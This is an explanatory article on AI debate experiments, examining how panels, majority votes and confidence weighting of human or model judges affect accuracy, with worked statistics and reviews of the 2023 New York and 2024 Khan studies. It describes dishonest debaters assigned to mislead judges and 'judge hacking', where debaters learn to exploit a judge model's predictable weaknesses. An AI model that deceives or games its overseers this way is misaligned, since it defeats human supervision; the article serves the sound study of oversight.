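# Panels, juries and majority votes as judges in AI debate experiments

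## Debates, judges and the ways to combine verdicts

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right. Researchers have tested the idea since 2018, first on images of handwritten digits and later on short stories and scientific claims. They usually report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match an answer the experimenters already know.

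Different judges make different mistakes. Courts and electorates have long dealt with this by combining the judgments of several people, and a few debate experiments have tried the same. Many more have used several judges without combining their verdicts, which is easy to miss in a summary of the results.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the game in five steps. Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads everything and decides who won. The fifth step is a payoff rule that makes the game zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to favour whoever made the most useful true statement.

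*AI safety via debate* uses the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can still follow each step. The full tree of arguments for and against every destination is too big to show anyone, but two strong debaters who each choose their best arguments trace one path through it, and the outcome is evidence about the rest of the tree.

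All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty wins, and training a system to win debates also trains it to be honest. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge can only run computations whose running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. If one system gives this judge a proof to check, the judge can settle problems in the class NP. With two optimal debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also includes problems such as perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns. They call this only an analogy and say that whether human judges are good enough is an empirical question.

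In the original proposal, the judge's verdict is also a training signal. It rewards one debater, and after training the system can answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict the judge's decisions and using it to judge most debates. A predictable weakness in the judge would then do lasting damage, since debaters could learn to win by exploiting it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this failure judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It is one of the main reasons for using more than one judge.

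### Why the judge knows less

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote that a debate experiment is useful only if the debaters know more than the judge, since otherwise direct questions are enough. They added that the judge must be able to check at least some facts, so the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw would not be a useful topic.

Debate is meant for AI systems well beyond human judges. No such systems were available in 2018, so Irving and colleagues simulated the gap by giving the debaters more information than the judge, rather than better reasoning. In their one experiment, the debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each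 committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In OpenAI's plain-language companion piece, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the hidden image stands in for information too large for a human to take in.

Later experiments differed in whether they hid information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a long story, of which the judge could read only short quotations. Carro and colleagues hid nothing, but used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters and non-experts or weaker models as judges. A judge who cannot read a fictional story has almost no way of knowing the answer beforehand, but a judge of a claim about nuclear fusion may well know it already, so Carro and colleagues asked their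 judges for an answer both before and after the debate.

Experiments also differ from the 2018 proposal in how debaters get their answers. In the proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one to test whether the honest side wins.

### Consultancy, the comparison condition

Michael and colleagues measured what the opponent contributes by using a baseline without one, which they called consultancy. The judge sees the same two answers but talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one of them. That answer is assigned at random and has a 50% chance of being correct. The consultant can write twice as much as a debater, so the judge has the same amount of text to read per round.

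Consultancy is designed as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs steer its training. If raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF rewards a model for sounding truthful. The consultant tries to mislead the judge exactly half the time, while an ordinary model trained with RLHF might do so only occasionally. A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores 50%, the same as a judge who tosses a coin in a debate, which makes the two conditions comparable. Michael and colleagues measured 84% judge accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies.

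*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) connects the consultancy baseline to everyday use, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest that debate may add adversarial information that helps a weaker judge decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct. Not every later experiment has reproduced debate's advantage over consultancy.

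### Four designs that share a name

Researchers and readers apply "multi-judge" to at least four set-ups, and only some of them combine verdicts.

The most common design uses many judges but assigns only one to each debate. Michael and colleagues had 19 people who served as debaters and judges, and one person judged each debate. Their 84% accuracy is therefore an average over verdicts from different people. Adding judges makes such an average depend less on one person's habits, but the verdict in each debate is still one person's opinion.

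Other experimenters show the same debates to several judges and measure each judge's accuracy separately, though the accuracies could be averaged. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues re-ran the same matches with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges to compare how well models of different ability pick the correct side.

Judges' average accuracy can be very different from the accuracy of their majority vote, though. Suppose three judges score 70%, 60% and 50% on the same set of debates, for an average of 60%. If all three are right on 40% of the debates and only one is right on each of the others, the majority vote is correct 40% of the time. If exactly two are right on 90% of the debates and none on the rest, it is correct 90% of the time. Both patterns fit the three individual scores, so working out the vote's accuracy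 requires the judges' verdicts on each debate.

Strictly, combining verdicts means that several judges decide the same debate and a rule turns their verdicts into one, which the experimenter scores. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 because they worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear. Their first proposed remedy was a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, and their second was to give more weight to people who judge better. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of vote, and they describe earlier debate experiments as relying on a single judge per instance.

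The remaining design is deliberation, where the judges discuss the debate among themselves before they give their final verdicts. Irving and Askell thought that this might work better than a majority vote, and left the experiment for social scientists to run. The panel produces a single verdict only if the judges must agree. Otherwise each judge gives their own verdict, which the discussion may have changed, and the verdicts are not combined. Carro and colleagues therefore count groups when agreement is forced and individuals when discussion is free. Percentages of groups and percentages of individuals are different quantities, though they can look the same in a results table.

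In the systems usually called "multi-agent debate", several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, sometimes until they agree. The models don't have to defend assigned sides, and there is no separate, weaker judge. A vote at the end combines the participants' own answers. This process is more like judges deliberating than like debate in the sense of Irving and colleagues.

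### What a majority vote can do

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. He assumed that a group chooses by majority between two options, one of them correct, and that its members vote independently, each with the same probability p > 1/2 of being right. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

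If three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any one of the three could be wrong. The majority vote is right in either case, so the panel's accuracy is 64.8%. Seven such judges reach about 71%. These gains are useful but modest, and reaching 90% would take about forty such judges.

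Adding two judges to a panel can change the result only when the existing majority is a single vote. The other votes then cancel out, leaving one judge to decide. If each judge is independently right with probability p, the two new judges correct a wrong result when that judge is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)p², or 0.144 for p = 0.6. They overturn a right result with probability p(1 − p)², or 0.096. The first probability is larger whenever p is above one half, which is why the larger panel is more accurate.

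When independent judges are each right less than half the time, adding more pairs of judges makes the majority less accurate. If each judge is right 45% of the time, a majority of three is right only 42.5% of the time, and a majority of seven about 39%. Irving and Askell wrote that a majority vote can amplify weakly good judgment into strong judgment, or weakly bad judgment into worse. They suspected that debate has a similar effect, helping judges above some threshold of ability and misleading those below it, but they offered this only as an intuition. If they are right, both the debate and the vote could make a panel of weak judges less accurate.

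Independence is the assumption that debate judges are least likely to meet, because they all read the same transcript. Irving and Askell ran into a version of this problem in an informal trial. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science with a layperson present, and several more laypeople then received the finished transcript. The layperson who was present misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. The honest side's case has the same gap for everyone who reads that transcript, however many readers there are.

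A majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge simply because some debates are harder than others. Suppose that judges decide independently within each debate and are right 90% of the time on half of the debates. On the other half, they are right only 30% of the time because the false answer sounds better, perhaps because most people already believe it. Each judge's overall accuracy is 60%. A panel of three is right 97.2% of the time on the easy half and 21.6% on the hard half, for an average of 59.4%. That is slightly worse than one judge, and a panel of seven does even worse.

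| Judges | One judge | Panel of three | Panel of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 60.0% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| Independent, right 45% of the time | 45.0% | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Right 90% of the time on easy debates, 30% on hard ones | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.2% |

Adding more and more judges would make the panel in the bottom row nearly always right on the easy debates and nearly always wrong on the hard ones, so its accuracy would fall towards 50%. A researcher who knew only that the judges average 60% would have predicted the results in the top row.

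### Counting the votes that are really there

Errors that fall on the same debates more often than independent errors would are correlated errors. A standard way to express what they cost is the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as the actual panel:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Here k is the number of judges and $\bar{r}$ is the mean correlation between the errors of two judges. $\bar{r}$ is 0 when one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when they always err together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent judgments divides their variance by k, but the reduction is smaller when errors are positively correlated. $k_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judgments whose average would have the same variance.

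In the mixed case from the table, two judges are both right in 81% of easy debates and 9% of hard ones, or 45% of debates overall. If their verdicts were independent across the whole set, the figure would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Dividing the excess of 0.09 by the variance of a single verdict, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, gives a correlation of 0.375. Seven judges are then equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.375), or about 2.15 independent votes, less than half a vote more than the 1.71 for three judges. No number of judges can exceed 1 / 0.375, or about 2.67 votes. The correlation has to be estimated from data, and several groups have measured it for language models that judge tasks other than debates.

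The panel of seven in this example is less accurate than any of its members, even though it has 2.15 effective votes. The formula accounts for how much random variation the panel averages away, but not for debates on which most judges lean the wrong way.

### Letting some judges count for more

A majority vote gives every verdict equal weight, whether the judge is nearly certain or almost guessing. In a confidence-weighted vote, each judge reports a confidence along with the verdict, and each side's score is the sum of its supporters' confidences. Suppose one judge picks answer A with a confidence of 95 out of 100, and two pick answer B with 40 and 45. B wins the majority vote by two to one, but A wins the weighted vote by 95 to 85. If the two doubtful judges had each reported 50, B would have won the weighted vote by 100 to 95, so a fairly small difference in how judges use the scale can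 decide a debate.

There is a good theoretical case for weighting judges' votes unequally. If judges err independently and each judge's true accuracy p is known, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For judges who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best judge outvotes the other two combined and the panel is right 90% of the time. A plain majority vote among the same three judges is right only 79.2% of the time, which is worse than relying on the best judge alone.

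In practice nobody knows p, so reported confidence is used instead, and how well this works is an open question for each group of judges. A person who says 95 on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" confident has not claimed to be right 95 times in 100. Someone who is confidently wrong also does more damage under this rule than under a majority vote. Some researchers therefore recalibrate the reported numbers before using them as weights, rescaling them usually to reduce exaggerated ones. Irving and colleagues also considered basing weights on how a person's judgments compare with stronger signals, such as a majority vote, or on separate tests. They considered tests because earlier psychologists had used measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness to partly predict how strongly people's prior beliefs distort their reasoning.

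### Agreement between judges

When several judges decide the same debates, researchers can also report how often the judges agree. They use three measures, which can give very different results on the same data. When a debate has two possible answers, three judges must either be unanimous or split two to one. Suppose they decide ten debates and are unanimous in four and split in six.

The unanimity rate is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Raw agreement is the share of pairs of judges who agree, averaged over the debates. All three pairs agree in a unanimous debate and one of the three agrees in a split debate, so the average is (4 × 1 + 6 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.60. This is only 0.10 above the average three judges would get by tossing coins. Raw agreement can't fall below one third here, because three judges choosing between two answers cannot all differ.

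Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Write P for the raw agreement and E for the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often the judges choose each side overall:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - E}{1 - E}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the thirty verdicts divide evenly between the two sides, E is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. If 70% of the verdicts go to one side, E rises to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and kappa drops to 0.02 / 0.42, about 0.05, even though the judges agree just as often.

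The researcher chooses what counts as a "side", and the choice changes kappa. If the researcher labels thirty verdicts by the debater they favour, first or second, they may divide evenly. If the labels are instead correct and incorrect, and the judges are right 70% of the time, the same verdicts divide 70 to 30. The same data then has a kappa of 0.20 with the first labelling and 0.05 with the second. In the second labelling, kappa is also an estimate of the correlation $\bar{r}$ in the formula for effective votes, so a low value favours taking a vote. Three judges with a kappa of 0.05 would count as about 2.7 independent ones.

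None of these statistics measures accuracy. In the example of ten debates, with four unanimous panels and judges who are right 70% of the time, the majority could be right in 7 debates or in 9. It is right in 7, no better than a single judge, if all four unanimous panels are right and three of the six split panels have a correct majority. It is right in 9 if three unanimous panels are right, one is wrong, and all six split panels have a correct majority. Raw agreement, unanimity and kappa are the same in both cases.

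Irving and Askell suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges as one possible way to identify good judges. They wanted filters that would work without an independent source of truth, but noted that experimenters would still need such a source to test the filters. If two of three judges fall for the same false argument, a filter based on agreement would mark down the one who was not fooled.

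## New York University, 2023: one questioning judge for each debate

Between February and August 2023, Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies at New York University. Their 19 participants were twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, because the first debate would have revealed part of the plot.

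The stories were old science fiction and averaged about 28,000 characters. Because the judges could not read them, most started without an opinion. In 91% of debates, the first probability the judge gave was between 45% and 55%.

### Questions that other readers had voted on

The questions came from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Twenty-two hired writers composed the questions, each with four possible answers. For each question, five readers had 40 seconds to search the text and five more seconds to answer. Another three or five people answered after reading the whole text without a time limit. A majority vote of these untimed readers and the question's writer set the answer key. If most of the timed readers were wrong, the question went into the hard half of the dataset.

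Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that every reader with no time limit had answered correctly. Those readers' votes had also set the answer key, so this amounts to requiring that they all agreed. The false answer in each debate also came from their votes, as it was the option they most often named as the best distractor.

If five people guessed among four options, at least three would be wrong about 90% of the time, so a wrong majority among the hurried readers doesn't mean that they favoured the same false answer. The debate judges also began close to 50%, so the study provides little evidence about the situation where majority votes do most harm, when most judges lean towards the same false answer before they start.

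The answer key contains errors. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to three new readers, the majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of them, and on 89.1% of the hard ones. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of each question to estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. One debate was about the specialties of two doctors. The story gives these as medicine and surgery, but the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". Judges had to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, even if they disagreed with it, and a panel would have had to do the same.

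### What a verdict cost the judge

The judge began each debate by giving a probability for each answer. Each debater then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns. On each of their turns, the judge could write up to 750 characters of questions and comments, and gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. The judge then either asked for another round or ended the debate, in which case the latest probabilities became the verdict.

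Michael and colleagues scored each verdict as

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. Suppose a judge continues twice and stops at 80% for answer A. If A is correct, the score is log₂ 0.8 − 0.10, or about −0.42. If B is correct, only 20% was on the right answer, and the score is −2.42.

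This rule rewards honest probabilities. If the judge in the example really is right 80% of the time in such cases, reporting 80% gives an average score of −0.82. Reporting 99% would lower the average to −1.44, because the rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. It also deducts 0.05 per round, because debaters with unlimited rounds would eventually reveal the whole story. The deduction is small enough that a judge at 90% gains from another round if it adds even two percentage points of confidence.

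### The result and the mistakes

Judge accuracy was 84% across 154 debates and 74% across 96 consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no detectable advantage. Michael (2024) cautioned in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the result with human debaters came from a single domain.

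The judges' average score in human debates was −0.89, hardly better than the −1 they would have got by answering 50% at the start and stopping. The score was low partly because of the penalty for extra rounds and partly because judges were overconfident. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong and tagged the causes of each error, often more than one.

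| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest debater played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
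| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

The percentages in each column are based on only about 25 mistakes, so a quarter of the debate mistakes is about six debates. In one of them, the judge stopped after the opening statements with 70% on the wrong answer, partly because "there is likely to be no follow up". Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first, or after a change of mind. It isn't clear that this would help model judges. *When does debate help a weak judge* tested model judges on code, logic and maths and found no benefit from rebuttals, though the critic was free to agree with the other side.

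More judges would help with some of these mistakes, since a second judge might notice an argument the first missed or read the question properly. But they couldn't make up for a passage that the honest debater never quoted, or for a lie that nobody had the chance to answer.

### Why a second judge is hard to add

The judge's questions partly determine what is in the transcript. One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the false one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the correct answer only a 30% probability. The judge then asked what an ambulance had to do with the plan and, a round later, how exactly Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater replied with a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice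 in a stolen car. The judge ended the debate with the correct answer at 99%.

Another participant judged a consultancy on the same question, where the consultant argued for the false answer. This judge asked for a summary, then for the first and last 500 characters of the story, and later for proof that Pashkov was not an impostor. Neither the judge nor the consultant mentioned the passage about the stolen car, and the judge finished with 60% confidence in the wrong answer.

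A panel could read the finished transcript instead, but the first judge would already have shaped the debate. The debaters addressed that judge's doubts, and the debate ended when the judge was satisfied or gave up. The transcript also includes the first judge's probabilities, which could sway later readers. The experimenter could delete the probabilities and the judge's questions, but many of the debaters' replies would then make little sense.

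The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, from the AI company Anthropic, used a model judge that asked no questions. It read two finished arguments about a QuALITY question, and any number of judges could read the same pair. But Michael and colleagues had tried debates without judge interaction in their pilot and found them worse. Judges remained confused about basic points, debaters couldn't tell whether they had already refuted a point, and debates often ended too early because the honest side overestimated the strength of its case.

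If the panel questions the debaters together, the judges must share the space for questions, and the debaters must divide their replies among them. Each judge learns what worries the others, so their verdicts are no longer independent. Debaters who can see three sets of probabilities know which judge is undecided and can write for that person alone. The panel also needs a rule for when to stop, since one judge may be ready to decide while another still wants an answer.

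### Several debates on one question

Separate debates on the same question, each with its own judge, would avoid most of these problems, but every debate would have to be paid for. Michael and colleagues ran more than one debate on some questions because they originally wanted to see how much the outcome varied, and the average was 1.45 human debates per question. Each repeat was a new debate with its own transcript. The protocol gives every debate one judge, and the appendices describe no exception.

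The repeats give a hint about whether a vote across separate debates would work. Michael and colleagues scored correct verdicts as 1 and wrong ones as 0, then compared the variance among verdicts on the same question with the variance among all verdicts. If some questions fooled nearly everyone and others nearly no one, the variance within questions would be clearly lower. In human debates, it was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall, so there is no sign that judges' errors gathered on particular questions. This is encouraging for a vote, but the comparison rests on few repeats, and judges who share a transcript may well err together more often than judges of separate debates.

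No two judges decided the same debate, so the study has no figure for inter-judge agreement, but it does report differences in skill. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that gives each judge a separate skill level, to check whether debate looked better only because different people had judged the two conditions. Debate's advantage remained statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.0487). The model's estimates imply that a typical judge is right in about 86% of human debates, a judge one standard deviation less skilled in about 79%, and a judge one standard deviation more skilled in about 90%.

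That spread is narrower than the raw records suggest, which matters when weighting votes by skill. The logarithmic rule for independent judges would give infinite weight to a judge with a perfect record, letting that judge overrule everyone else on the basis of a few debates that may have been easy.

Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) have deposited the study's data in the university's archive, so later researchers could show the finished debates to a panel and directly measure how much its members agree.

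### Averaging probabilities or counting votes

Because these judges gave probabilities, a panel of them could reach a verdict by averaging those probabilities. Suppose three judges put 65%, 75% and 5% on answer A. Two of the three favour A, so A wins a majority vote. The average probability of A is (65 + 75 + 5) / 3, or 48.3%, so a panel that averages narrowly chooses B.

A confidence-weighted vote would choose A by 140 to 95. It adds the first judge's 65% to A's total but leaves out the 35% that judge gave B. An average counts both, so a judge's influence on the result is small near 50% and grows toward 0% or 100%.

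Whether the third judge should have so much influence depends on whether judges who are 95% confident are right 95% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that judges in the New York debates who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Replacing the third judge's 95% with 88% raises the probability on A from 5% to 12%. The average becomes 50.7%, so the panel chooses A instead of B. Judges of human debates who were less than 90% confident tended to be underconfident, so correcting the other two verdicts would probably favour A further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up on the same dataset, trained a calibrated model as the judge.

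If we score each judge with the same logarithmic rule and leave out the charge for rounds, averaging guarantees that the panel's probability never scores worse than the judges do on average. A majority vote has no such guarantee. In the example, if A is correct, the three judges score −0.62, −0.42 and −4.32, an average of −1.79, while the panel's 48.3% scores −1.05. Judge accuracy would still count the panel as wrong, whereas a majority vote would have picked A.

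## The 2024 studies: screened human judges and model judges compared one by one

In the New York experiment people wrote most of the debates, so getting another verdict on the same question took a lot of work. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and these can produce a new debate for every judge in a few minutes. The questions again came from QuALITY, and the judges could not read the stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. For each argument the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Software checked the quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones.

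The team ran debate and consultancy in two versions each. In the static version, the judge reads a finished transcript and chooses an answer. In the interactive version, the judge can comment or ask questions between rounds.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers as judges through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the judges answered 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they answered 24 hard questions about science fiction stories and saw no answers. The team then dismissed nine of the judges.

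Khan's team wanted to choose judges without an answer key to the hard questions, so they used two substitutes for accuracy. They measured how closely each judge's answers matched the consensus across questions, and dropped the bottom quarter. They also rated each judge's written explanations as high, medium or low in quality, and dropped anyone rated low. A quarter of the 30 judges is seven or eight, so the team dropped only one or two for their explanations alone.

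Agreement with a consensus can stand in for accuracy if the consensus is usually right. Suppose it is right on a share c of the questions and a judge is right on a share p, and the judge's mistakes fall independently of the mistakes in the consensus. With two possible answers, the judge agrees with the consensus when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = pc + (1-p)(1-c)$$

If the consensus is right 90% of the time (c = 0.9), a judge who is right 90% of the time agrees with it 82% of the time, and a judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with it 66% of the time. If c is 0.5, every judge agrees with the consensus half the time, so the score can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. If c is below 0.5, less accurate judges get higher scores.

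On 24 questions, the two judges in this example would agree with the consensus about 20 and 16 times, and each count typically varies by about two by chance. Twenty-four questions are therefore enough to identify a judge who is hardly reading, but not to distinguish a good judge from a slightly better one. Half of the 24 were consultancies. If the team assigned them as in the main experiment, some judges were given more dishonest consultants than others, and probably disagreed with the consensus more often partly for that reason.

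Khan and colleagues looked at accuracy only after they had chosen which judges to keep. Ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement, which suggests that the consensus was right on most questions.

### What the screen can cost a panel

Screening judges by how often they agree with each other also penalizes the one judge who isn't fooled when the others are. Removing such judges can raise the average accuracy of the individuals who remain but make the panel less accurate.

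In a hypothetical example, a large pool of judges answers a set of questions, 80% of them easy and 20% misleading. Three quarters of the judges are right on 90% of the easy questions but only 30% of the misleading ones. The other quarter are right on 70% of both kinds, perhaps because they are sceptical of everything. On average, the pool is right on 40% of the misleading questions, so the consensus on those is wrong. The typical judges agree with the consensus 86% of the time, and the sceptics only 62%. A rule that drops the quarter of judges who agree least with the consensus therefore removes all the sceptics.

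| | Before the screen | After the screen |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Majority of three | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Majority of seven | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Correlation between two judges' errors | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Effective votes in a panel of seven | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The screen raises a single judge's accuracy by two points. It makes no real difference for a panel of three, and it lowers the accuracy of a panel of seven by two and a half points, because it removed the people who sometimes got the misleading questions right.

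The accuracy check would not have revealed this problem, because in the example, too, the judges who agree most with the consensus are the most accurate. To find it, the team would have needed to test whether the remaining judges made their mistakes on the same questions.

The danger was probably small in this experiment, because few judges could have had a prior opinion about a little-known story from the 1950s. Khan and colleagues later read through the wrong verdicts and attributed only 5% of those in debates to a false intuition. A similar screen would be more worrying for debates on nutrition or nuclear power, where many judges could start from the same false belief. Any agreement statistic for the 21 remaining judges would also be hard to compare with those from other studies, since the team had chosen these judges partly for agreeing.

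### The 953 verdicts

In the main test, all 21 judges received the same 47 questions, and a rotating schedule assigned each judge one of the four protocols for each question. This produced 953 verdicts, with four to eight for each question under each protocol and an average of about five.

Those four to eight people each judged a different debate, however, so each debate had one judge, as in New York. The software generated a new transcript for every judge, even when two judges had the same question and protocol.

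Judges were correct 88% of the time in debate, 78% in consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The advantage of debate was clear in the static version (p = 0.001) and narrower in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Static and interactive debates had identical accuracy, which surprised Khan's team. This result favors using panels, since any number of people can read a finished transcript without sharing the questioning.

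The judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read every case and tagged the causes, sometimes several for one verdict. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had picked poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter. In 26%, the honest debater had not properly answered the other side, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to support with quotations. The judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25% of the cases, and in 4% had clicked the wrong answer by mistake.

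In a survey during the project, 81% of the 16 judges who replied said they mostly used the quotations to decide. As in New York, a second reader of the same transcript could help only with the judge's own mistakes. A different debate on the same question might include a passage that the first one left out.

Accuracy also varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. Khan and colleagues plotted each judge's accuracy but gave no figure for the spread. They traced the difference to dishonest consultants, whom some judges resisted much better than others. When consultants were honest, the spread was about the same as in debate.

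Some of this spread is chance. Each judge decided only about 23 debates and 23 consultancies, so even if all 21 judges were equally good, their observed accuracies would vary with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in debate and 8 or 9 in consultancy. The figure is higher for consultancy because results vary more when accuracy is closer to 50%. Chance alone would therefore make the spread somewhat narrower in debate.

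### Pooling verdicts from separate debates

Khan and colleagues did combine their human verdicts, in an appendix. For each question and protocol they pooled the available verdicts and tried four rules:

- take the answer of the most confident judge
- take the majority's answer and break ties at random
- add up the confidences behind each answer
- square the confidences before adding them

To estimate the accuracy of, say, three votes, they applied the rule to every possible group of three and averaged the results.

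All four rules improved accuracy in every protocol. The two that added up confidences did best, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Five independent judges who were each right 88% of the time would reach 98.6% by majority vote, so the verdicts must have been fairly close to independent. This estimate is rough because, with 47 questions, each one is worth about two percentage points, and the gap between 95% and 98% is only one or two questions.

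Judges gave confidences from 55% to 95% in their chosen answers. On this scale, squaring the confidences matters most when a lone judge is confident. Two judges at 55% outweigh one at 95% in a plain sum, by 110 to 95, but the lone judge wins by 9,025 to 6,050 after squaring. If only the confidence in the chosen answer counts, the plain sum can never overrule a two-to-one majority, and in small panels its main advantage is breaking ties better than a coin toss. The description of the rule could also mean an average of the judges' probabilities, in which case the judge at 95% would win.

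It was reasonable to weight these judges' verdicts by their confidence. After the screening week, all of them had spent an hour or two on a calibration game, because many had misread the earlier scoring rule as always favoring maximum confidence. In the test they were, if anything, underconfident in debates. Dropping static-debate verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were 94% accurate on those.

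Strictly speaking, none of this tests a panel, because each pooled verdict came from a different judge and a different debate. Khan and colleagues said they did not know whether the change of judge or the change of debate mattered more. The wrong verdicts suggest that the change of debate contributed a good deal, since the most common cause by far was poor quotations by the honest debater. Settling the question would require showing the same transcripts to several people, as Carro's group did in 2026.

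### Asking one model again

Khan and colleagues did combine verdicts when the judge was a model. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate transcript several times, with a setting that makes its answers vary, and took the majority verdict. Using three votes raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points and cut errors by 19%, but adding more votes brought no further gain.

Those two figures imply that accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%. A majority vote of three independent judges, each 79% accurate, would have reached 88.6%, so the model's repeated verdicts were well short of independent. This is what one would expect if the model's verdict varies on some debates and is consistently wrong on others, since repetition can correct errors only in the first group.

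In consultancy, the same procedure lowered accuracy by up to half a point. A judge who tends to believe consultants is usually right when the consultant is honest and usually wrong otherwise. Voting makes the verdict right more often in the first case and wrong more often in the second, as it does with easy and hard debates, and the loss can outweigh the gain.

### The same debate in both orders

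Khan and colleagues separately scored four models as judges: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest. With the best debaters, model judges reached 76% in debate, 54% in consultancy and 48% with only the question and answers, all below the human figures.

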